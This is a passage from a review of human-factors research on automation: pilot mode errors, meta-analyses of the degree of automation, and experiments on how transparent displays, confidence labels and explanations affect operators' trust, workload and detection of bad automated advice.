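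Pilots also have good reason to watch the basic instruments closely, because airspeed and altitude show directly whether the aircraft is safe, whatever the automation is doing. But these instruments usually reveal a mode error only after it has begun to affect the flight.

### What twenty pilots can establish

Twenty pilots are enough to show that a gap in knowledge is widespread. If 16 of 20 leave out a step, the proportion among similar pilots is probably between 56% and 94%, and even 56% would concern an airline.

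Twenty operators are far too few for most comparisons between displays. Suppose that five of ten operators miss a failure with one display, and only one of ten misses it with another. The second display would be a large improvement if the difference were real, but the difference is not statistically significant. A finding of "no effect" in a small study may therefore mean only that the study had too few operators to detect one.

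Participants in simulator studies also expect trouble. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had volunteered, knew that an observer was recording their actions, and answered many questions about the automation. They were probably more alert to the automation than on an ordinary flight, yet some took minutes to notice the lost glideslope. Because of this heightened alertness, a simulator study cannot measure how often pilots would miss the same failure after months of uneventful flying.

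In some respects the simulator was easier than a real flight. Sarter and Woods told pilots to take their time and disregard the weather, and the instructor prepared the cockpit for them. A short session also cannot reproduce the slow loss of manual skill that worried Bainbridge.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

None of these studies shows whether the pilots would have coped better with less automation. Onnasch and colleagues addressed this question in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a particular job or took on later stages of it. The stages were gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system that recommends a treatment is therefore more automated than one that stops at a diagnosis.

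For each experiment, the analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
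| operators' workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve normal performance while leaving people less able to take over. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The effect on workload was borderline, and individual experiments often gave conflicting results.

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer much more when automation chose actions as well as interpreting information. In experiments that spanned both kinds of automation, the average correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The idea is plausible, because people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation first. But the figure comes from only two experiments, so the idea is a promising hypothesis at most.

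Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. All but four of the experiments used students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning present those four separately and add their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator with four levels of automation for their procedures.

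| Participants | Normal performance with more automation | Performance after a failure | Workload ratings | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| military personnel routing drones | worse | not reported | not reported | no effect |
| military personnel supervising several drones | no effect | not reported | not reported | no effect |
| air traffic controllers | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
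| airline pilots | better | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| licensed nuclear operators | no effect | not reported | no effect | better |

Contrary to expectation, only the airline pilots performed better with more automation, and the nuclear operators' situation awareness improved rather than declined. One possible reason for this improvement is that operators who spend less time carrying out procedures have more time to watch the plant.

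However, the table has very little information about what happens after a failure, which is the most important question. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured this, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have therefore shown that the evidence that automation worsens performance after a failure comes almost entirely from laboratory tasks, but not that professionals are unaffected.

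When Onnasch and colleagues combined the experiments, they treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. Because professionals are hard to recruit in large numbers, some of the zeros in the table could be due to small samples. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this ranking method too, but they used it for their experiment so that the results would be comparable.

They go further and question whether "more automation" is a useful concept. They cite a US aviation working group's finding that several airlines had tried to base their policies on a fixed scale of automation levels, then abandoned it. Pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in too many ways to fit on one scale. At a drilling industry workshop, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

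Sarter and Woods had reached a related conclusion from their studies of pilots. Pilots frequently had trouble moving between intermediate modes, though discussions of automation often focused on manual takeover. A pilot might switch to a simpler mode to follow an instruction from air traffic control, then lose track of which targets were still active, a problem that a ranking from less to more automation does little to describe.

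The dispute also leaves open whether better feedback would reduce the drawbacks of automation. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether the type of display made a difference and found no clear pattern, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

### A more transparent display for army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested a more transparent display with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators used a desktop multitasking test instead of a flight simulator. They had to respond to warning lights, retune radios when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on a target, and balance fuel levels.

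Automation could take over any of the four tasks when the aviator's estimated workload was too high, and give it back to the aviator when the workload was too low. The estimate came from a model of the tasks, not from measurements of the aviator. The automation was deliberately imperfect, scoring about 80% on most tasks, similar to or slightly better than a novice's score.

The experiment varied two features:

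- The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for handing over a task. The opaque display had only a set of switches.
- With voluntary handover, the system suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the system made the change and the aviator could not prevent or reverse it.

Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations, with SAGAT freezes to measure situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload, and recommended opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default for demanding operations. But their published average scores do not fit that conclusion well.

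| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
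| rated trust in the system's performance, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display impaired multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights, and that the opaque display helped aviators anticipate events. But in their table, the aviators did better on all three measures with the transparent display. The differences were statistically significant. Only the scores for understanding the situation were better with the opaque display.

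A mix-up over signs could explain part of this discrepancy. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores in their analysis so that higher numbers always meant higher workload, which makes the direction of an effect easy to misread. But they did not reverse the anticipation scores, which show the largest conflict. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from operators.

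Transparency had no significant effect on the aviators' trust ratings, or on their workload ratings during or after the task. Its effects on pupil size and heart rhythm were not significant either, after correction for the number of comparisons. The panel also gave aviators some control over how the automation made its decisions, so the experiment did not test extra information alone.

The results for voluntary handover are more consistent. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the decision, whichever display they had, and their radio scores were higher. Some of the gain in understanding may be because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves. This is still a benefit, because operators who hand over a task themselves know who is doing it. However, aviators scored slightly lower with voluntary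 handover on questions about the immediate state of the display.

With voluntary handover, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It could equally be overtrust, because the automation made mistakes that someone needed to notice. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the aviators who looked less also missed more of its errors.

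Vogl and colleagues suggest showing the extra information on demand or in quieter periods. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. For autonomous ships, whose operators may supervise them from the shore, they similarly recommend estimating the operator's state and adjusting how much the system explains.

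A display that hides explanations when workload is high could spare busy operators from reading what they have no time for. But it would also be another automated system that acts without a command. If an explanation disappears, the operator needs to know whether the display has hidden it because of the workload or there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, a display meant to make automation easier to observe would add a hidden mode.

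## Laboratory experiments on transparency, trust and workload

A laboratory experiment can detect differences between displays that a study of 20 pilots would probably miss, because students are much easier to recruit than pilots and each can make a hundred or more decisions in one session of a simple task. In many transparency experiments, participants choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from software that is sometimes wrong.

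### Good advice, bad advice and how to score the response

In the version used at the University of Western Australia, each mission offers two vehicles, such as a drone and a boat. The participant compares how long each would take to reach a search area, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. These factors have different weights, for instance 80% for time and 10% for each of the others. The participant must also adjust the figures for conditions along each route, such as a storm that adds 14 minutes. Software called the Recommender does the same calculation and proposes one vehicle. The participant accepts the proposal or chooses the other vehicle.

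Accepting good advice is a hit, and refusing bad advice is a correct rejection. The two mistakes are refusing good advice (disuse) and accepting bad advice (misuse).

Suppose participants receive 200 recommendations, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. The table compares three hypothetical displays.

| | Plain display | Display that explains the advice | Display that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
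| hits | 80% (120 of 150) | 90% (135 of 150) | 80% (120 of 150) |
| correct rejections | 60% (30 of 50) | 60% (30 of 50) | 90% (45 of 50) |
| correct decisions overall | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| bad recommendations accepted | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| bias, c | −0.29 | −0.51 | 0.22 |

The explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, but participants accept just as much bad advice as with the plain display. The error-exposing display also raises accuracy to 82.5%, and participants accept only a quarter as much bad advice. If participants lost ten points for accepting bad advice and one for refusing good advice, they would lose 230 points with the plain display, 215 with the explanations and 80 with the error-exposing display. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore hide how often participants accept bad advice, which is the result that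 matters most for safety.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell good advice from bad from how inclined they are to agree. Sensitivity is

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

where the false alarm rate is the share of bad advice that participants accept, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For the plain display, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 1.095, or about 1.10. Someone who accepted good and bad advice equally often would have a d′ of zero.

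Bias is

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

A negative c means a tendency to agree. When hits rise and correct rejections stay the same, d′ always rises and c always becomes more negative, so a growing bias is not separate evidence that people have become complacent. It does show that participants used their better judgement to accept more good recommendations rather than to reject more bad ones. If participants with the explanations had kept the original bias of −0.29, a d′ of 1.53 would have given them about 86% hits and 68% correct rejections, and they would have accepted 16 bad recommendations instead of 20.

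### A transparent Recommender

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave the vehicle task to 131 undergraduates. After 20 practice missions without the Recommender, each student completed 200 missions with it, half with a low-transparency display and half with a high-transparency display. They had up to 25 seconds for each decision. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. The students knew that it was "only reasonably reliable", and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

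Both displays showed how much weight the Recommender gave to time, discoverability and fuel. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each, with bar graphs of how it had calculated the scores. A symbol above a bar marked each condition the Recommender had taken into account, next to the amount that condition had added or subtracted.

Students could therefore see the Recommender's mistakes. If it had overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph, and if it had miscalculated the effect, the number on the graph did not match the number on the map. Refusing every plan that contained a mistake would not have worked, because 10% of the good recommendations contained a mistake that did not affect which vehicle was better.

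| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| hits | 86% | 91% |
| correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| workload rating, out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| trust rating, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| usability rating, out of 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Students accepted about seven of the 25 bad recommendations in each set of 100 missions, whichever display they had.

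These results favor transparency on almost every measure, and Tatasciore and colleagues call them strong support for it as a design principle. They also warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice. The trust ratings alone do not show overtrust, since both averages were below the midpoint of the scale.

In practice missions without the Recommender, students chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds per decision. With the Recommender, combining their hits and correct rejections in the right proportions gives an accuracy of about 82.5% for the low-transparency display and 86.5% for the high-transparency one. So the less transparent Recommender seems to have made students faster but no more accurate. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and students did them first.

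This is a common problem with automated aids. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* cites several studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best sensitivity they could have achieved. In the paper's own experiment, however, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to discriminate. The weak benefit in the vehicle task may therefore be partly because the Recommender was less accurate than the students it advised.

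### Labels that state confidence

About half of the students also saw a label on each recommendation. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and each appeared on half of the missions.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
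| hits | 87% | 91% |
| correct rejections | 74% | 64% |
| time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| workload rating, out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Students agreed more readily with advice labelled "highly confident" and decided faster, but they also caught fewer of its errors. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and students with labels did no better overall on any measure than students without them.

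When advice was labelled "somewhat confident", students correctly rejected 75% of the bad advice with the high-transparency display and 74% with the other display. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought the high-transparency display would be especially useful on these missions, because the label might prompt students to check the Recommender's working.

The label may have failed to help partly because even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely to be right than wrong. A student with no time to check anything should have accepted both kinds of advice, so the label could improve a decision only by leading to a better check. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on aircraft icing, by contrast, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported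 doing so. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

Other results are mixed. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", did help. Their participants were doing a second task at the same time, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on confidence information when they have less time to check advice.

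### Do other experiments find the same pattern?

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of transparency in a similar task. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, and neither workload nor response time increased. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe a base-defence experiment of this type in which both hits and correct rejections improved, and another in which the share of correct responses rose.

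Transparency can therefore improve error detection, though this may depend on the kind of error. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software gave bad advice when its reasoning left out outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who has that information and can see the reasoning only needs to notice what is missing. In the Western Australian task, students had to compare several numbers with a map to find an arithmetic mistake. Mercado and colleagues' software was also wrong in three of every eight missions, which gave participants more reason to check. But each participant saw only three bad recommendations per level of transparency, so one lucky guess could raise that person's correct rejection rate from 33% to 67%.

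A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues had the worst result for transparency. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more biased towards agreeing with advice, less likely to reject bad advice, and worse at telling good advice from bad. This drop in sensitivity (d′) already accounts for any increase in hits, where participants accepted good advice. In two later experiments by Tatasciore, Loft and others, greater transparency improved sensitivity, mostly through more hits, but again increased the bias towards agreeing.

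In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied the Recommender's reliability as well as its transparency. They divided 193 participants into four groups, one for each combination of reliability (65% or 90%) and display transparency (medium or high). The medium display showed the Recommender's final scores, and the high one showed how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A hit required both answers to be right, so participants could not score one just by agreeing with the Recommender.

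| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| hits | 88% | 94% |
| time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| workload (NASA-TLX) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| usability rating, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

High transparency prevented disuse of the less reliable Recommender. With the medium-transparency display, participants had fewer hits when the Recommender was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, but this difference disappeared with the high-transparency display. Participants could judge each recommendation by the reasoning behind it instead of rejecting good advice because of past mistakes.

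Transparency had no effect on correct rejections overall. With the high-transparency display, participants rejected 76% of the bad advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. The 65% figure is uncertain because the more reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information in only 12 of 120 missions, and some of those inaccuracies were harmless.

A more reliable aid can be safer overall even if its operator has a lower rate of correct rejections, because the aid gives less bad advice. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its operator accepts 35% of the bad advice, 3.5 bad recommendations get through in every 100 the aid makes. If it is wrong 35% of the time and the operator accepts 24% of the bad advice, 8.4 get through.

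Gegoff and colleagues also found that trust depended on reliability, not transparency. Average trust was 3.1 out of 5 for the 90% reliable Recommender and 2.3 for the 65% reliable one. Participants had not been told the exact reliability, so they had learned to trust the more reliable one more.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether reminding people to check advice carefully would help in the vehicle task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, they saw a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy or make transparency more useful. Transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. The reminder may have failed because it did not show participants which number was wrong.

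Interventions can make people more sceptical of advice without making them better at judging it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice with one of three interventions meant to improve how they used it. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This resembles a change in bias with little gain in sensitivity, because people who reject more advice, both good and bad, avoid some errors but lose some correct answers. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

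### Why trust and workload can improve without better error detection

Checking an aid's advice takes effort, and it is less worthwhile when the aid is usually right. Suppose a check takes one point of effort, always catches a bad recommendation, and saves five points when it does. If the aid is wrong 35% of the time, checking saves 1.75 points on average, which is more than the effort it takes. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, checking saves only half a point, which is less. A sensible operator would check the less reliable aid and mostly accept advice from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues draw on similar reasoning in theories of how people monitor machines to explain why participants caught a smaller share of the more reliable Recommender's errors. They also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles, where people accepted more advice without verifying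 it when the aid was more reliable.

Transparency makes checking the aid easier, which should encourage people to check. But if it also makes the aid seem more trustworthy, people may think checking is less necessary. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, correct rejections would stay about the same.

Another, simpler explanation is that the high-transparency graphs did part of the participants' arithmetic. Participants who used the Recommender's figures could decide faster and with less effort, and would usually be right because the figures were usually right. But when the Recommender made a mistake, they would copy it unless they went back to the map and redid the calculation themselves. This would explain why speed, workload and hits improved but correct rejections did not.

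If people stop checking because they trust the aid too much, showing them its past failures may help. If they are copying its arithmetic, it would be better to place the aid's figure beside the original from the map and highlight any difference. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants had not looked at the information or had looked without understanding it, and recommended eye tracking to find out.

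*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) provides some evidence that recommendations discourage scrutiny. Most of these experiments give participants extra information and a recommendation together, but this one separated the two. With a recommendation, participants chose vehicles faster and more accurately, but were worse at telling whether the displayed information was accurate. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

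#### Trust and where people look

If trust reduces checking, people who trust a system more should look at it less. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* by combining three experiments that measured both trust and eye movements. They used the three bases of trust that Lee and See described: performance, process and purpose. People who had more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. They found no such relationship for trust based on its process or purpose.

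This correlation supports the idea that trust replaces some monitoring, but the causation could run in the other direction. People who rarely look at an automated system will see fewer of its failures, and may trust its performance more for that reason.

The kind of trust also matters for transparency, because explaining how the software reached its advice mainly tells operators about its process. If trust based on process does not reduce looking, explaining an aid may be less risky than showing an operator a long record of success. This is only a possibility, because three experiments are few and could have missed a relationship. The trust questionnaires in the vehicle experiments used a single score, so we cannot tell which kind of trust transparency increased.

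In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), 34 people drove with and without automation. Those with higher trust looked at the in-vehicle displays sooner and for longer, although very high trust seemed to reduce attention to the displays that mattered for monitoring. A fair test has to measure whether people look at the information that would reveal an error, not just how much they look at the machine.

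#### What a lower workload rating means

A lower workload rating is usually a good sign, but it could mean that the operator did less of the task, not that the display made it easier. When students saw the confidence label "highly confident", they reported less workload and decided faster, but caught fewer errors. Based on workload and speed alone, the label would have seemed to help.

Extra information does not always reduce workload. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants found the task easier because the display used icons and graphs, whereas many earlier displays used text. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency raised NASA-TLX scores, mainly because participants reported more *physical* demand. The experimenters thought the extra reading caused this. In another experiment, participants' glances at the display lasted longer when it contained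 more information, which suggests they were doing more mental work.

Trust ratings also depend on the kind of information displayed. Bhaskara notes that in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the display included the software's uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display showed a robot's reasoning, but adding uncertainty did not raise it. These mixed results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' warning not to expect transparency to raise trust.

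### Pooled reviews

Several researchers have combined the experiments on transparency, and they have reached noticeably different conclusions.

In a 2020 review, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft compared the leading models of transparency and five experiments based on them. Van de Merwe and colleagues later searched more widely, narrowing 1,714 articles down to 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, more than half of them military.

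Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Rajabiyazdi did the same in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which describes research completed at the University of Toronto in 2023. A meta-analysis converts each experiment's result to a common scale and estimates the average effect, whereas a narrative review describes the results and looks for a pattern.

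| Review | Method | Conclusion about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | narrative, 5 experiments | some evidence of more accurate use, but more transparency did not consistently help |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | narrative, 17 experiments | promising when people respond to proposals or supervise automation |
| Sargent and colleagues | meta-analysis | transparency can go with more accurate use |
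| Rajabiyazdi | meta-analysis, 10 experiments | cannot conclude that transparency improves performance on average |

Tatasciore and colleagues cite the first three as evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without taking more time or raising perceived workload. Rajabiyazdi's failure to show an average benefit does not establish that there is none. The effects vary so much that transparency can help in several experiments while its average effect remains uncertain.

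Suppose ten experiments find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, and each has a standard error of 0.2. If the true effect is the same in all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.18 to 0.42, which is a clear benefit. If the true effect instead varies from one task to another, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.63, so a meta-analyst could not rule out an average effect of zero. Adding participants to the same ten experiments would barely narrow the interval. The analyst would need more experiments, or a way to predict which tasks benefit.

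The experiments do vary a great deal. In the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants did three different jobs:

- In six experiments, they responded to proposals, as in the vehicle task.
- In five, they supervised automation and stepped in when necessary.
- In six, they only monitored it.

The results were most encouraging for the first two jobs. A person who only monitors has no decision to make with the extra information, so it may do little to improve their performance.

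The word "transparency" also covers very different changes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments with an aid that advised participants how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. In an earlier experiment, participants often ignored the aid when it told them to turn left, because they had learned to turn right and pass behind the other ship. The experimenters then built this rule into the aid's algorithm and told participants about it, and participants followed the advice much more often. The instructions made the aid more transparent, but the aid also gave different advice, so the increase cannot be credited to transparency alone.

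Differences in measurement also make the results harder to interpret. Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and some found an improvement while others found no effect. In one, awareness improved when measured with SAGAT but not on a questionnaire in which participants rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues think the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, so some experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. Twelve of the 17 used participants without expertise in the simulated job.

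Experiments also measure performance differently. If one reports hits, another response time and a third overall accuracy, a meta-analyst can put the results on a common scale, but the average is hard to interpret. In the invented example above, the explanations would show a clear benefit if the analyst used hits or overall accuracy, and none if the analyst used correct rejections.

Experiments since these reviews have mostly strengthened the evidence from the vehicle task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which concerns operators who choose their own level of detail, reports a small to medium effect on accuracy, typically 0.43 standard deviations, in earlier Western Australian experiments with fixed displays. The consistency is reassuring, but the results come largely from one group of researchers using one task with mostly young participants, so they give little indication of how much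 the effect would vary in other jobs.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on who is doing the vehicle task. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants used displays with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency improved accuracy among people with better attention control but did not help those with poorer control. Experiments using the same display could therefore get different results if their participants differed in attention control. Meta-analyses could examine such differences directly, but only if experimenters measure attention control and report hits and correct rejections separately.

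## How much information is enough

Extra information takes time and attention to read, so designers have to decide how much to show. The right amount depends on what the operator will use it for. Someone learning how a system works can absorb far more than someone steering a robot arm. Details that help a person predict what a machine will do also do not always help them notice its mistakes.

### Enough to understand a system and to trust it

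In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's mental models of a music recommender. They varied the explanations' soundness and completeness separately. An explanation is sound if what it contains is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

The recommender looked for listeners who shared the participant's favourite artists. It then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each of which made a prediction by checking features such as tempo and loudness in turn. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, studied printed explanations, and said why they thought the software had picked each song.

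| Explanations | How the song was chosen | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound and complete | a sample of the real trees | 15 | yes |
| moderate on both | one simpler tree | 10 | no |
| sound but incomplete | a sample of the real trees | 5 | no |
| complete but unsound | a test of one feature | 15 | yes |

Most people who received the moderate explanations scored near the bottom for understanding, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected these explanations to strike the best balance. Those with sound and complete explanations had three of the four best scores. But people who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others, and those who saw the trees without the overview formed some of the worst mental models.

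Oversimplifying also caused problems. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose explanations mentioned only one feature, and one of them could not understand why the software kept returning to loudness. Their doubts were reasonable, because the software did use other features.

The experiment had only four or five people in each group, too few to settle the matter. The participants also had up to two hours and nothing urgent to do, so the results suggest more about what to include in a training course than on a cockpit display.

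For trust, a middling amount did best in an experiment by Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016). It involved 103 people on an online course who had graded their own essays and one another's. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Each learner saw one of three messages with the final grade:

- The low-transparency message gave the grade and said that it came from the learner's peers.
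- The medium one added that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- The high one also showed the original grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| Transparency | Grade was lower than expected | Grade was about as expected |
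|---|---|---|
| low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| high | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect overall, but it mattered when the grade was disappointing. In that case, explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust, but adding the individual grades reopened it. The extra figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the grades they disliked.

The high-transparency message added a different kind of information as well as more of it, so the experiment does not prove that trust always peaks at a medium amount. It also does not show which level of trust was right. A learner who saw erratic grades might have had good reason to trust the process less, in which case the medium message would have produced overtrust. A designer who stops adding information where trust is highest could easily leave out the evidence of a fault.

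### Too much to notice a mistake

An operator who must step in when a machine goes wrong needs, above all, to catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The visible versions showed how much the model added or subtracted for each feature. All four versions gave the same prices for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so only the presentation differed.

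Before seeing each price, participants guessed what the model would predict.

| Model | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average error in participants' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| two features, visible workings | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| eight features, visible workings | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| two features, hidden workings | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| eight features, hidden workings | $239,000 | $234,000 |
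| no model | not applicable | $331,000 |

People who could see the workings of a simple model were much better at predicting what it would do, but their own estimates were no more accurate. When the model had eight features, seeing its workings did not help people predict what it would do.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result.

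In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible workings disappeared. Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd features. To test this, they warned some participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment might be an outlier. The table gives average estimates for two apartments that the model overpriced, so lower figures mean people corrected more of the mistake.

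| Apartment | Visible workings | Hidden workings | Visible workings and message | Hidden workings and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three bathrooms in 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| three bathrooms in 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

The message helped more than hiding the formula did, and when people saw the message, showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the explanation that people had overlooked the problem, although no eye tracking was done to confirm it. The experimenters also knew in advance which apartments were unusual, which real warning systems do not.

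The participants were members of the public using a simple formula, and pilots or plant operators might do better. But the experiments show that predicting a machine's output is different from recognizing when it is wrong. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can predict its price for an unusual apartment, but still has to notice that the apartment is unusual to suspect that the price is wrong.

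Bhaskara found signs of a similar limit in a review of five earlier studies of people working with autonomous systems. Information about the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments adding still more information made it worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display included the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

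### Letting operators choose

Too much detail can distract operators and too little can mislead them, so one option is to let them choose how much they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this in two experiments with the vehicle-choosing task, using a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Participants used a low-transparency display, a high-transparency display, and one that let them choose between the two on each mission.

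In the first experiment, 73 students chose the detailed display on 39% of missions, and in the second, 88 students chose it on 43%. Choosing it caused no delay and little clutter, yet 12 students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it. Students tended to ask for detail more often on missions they had rated as harder, but not on those where a wrong choice would cost them more money.

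Letting students choose how much information to see did not make them significantly more accurate than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, it also raised their workload ratings, perhaps because choosing was an extra task.

The test was not ideal, because even the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, that display helped students who saw it in the last block of missions, but not those who saw it in the first. People may need practice before they can use the detail or judge when they need it.

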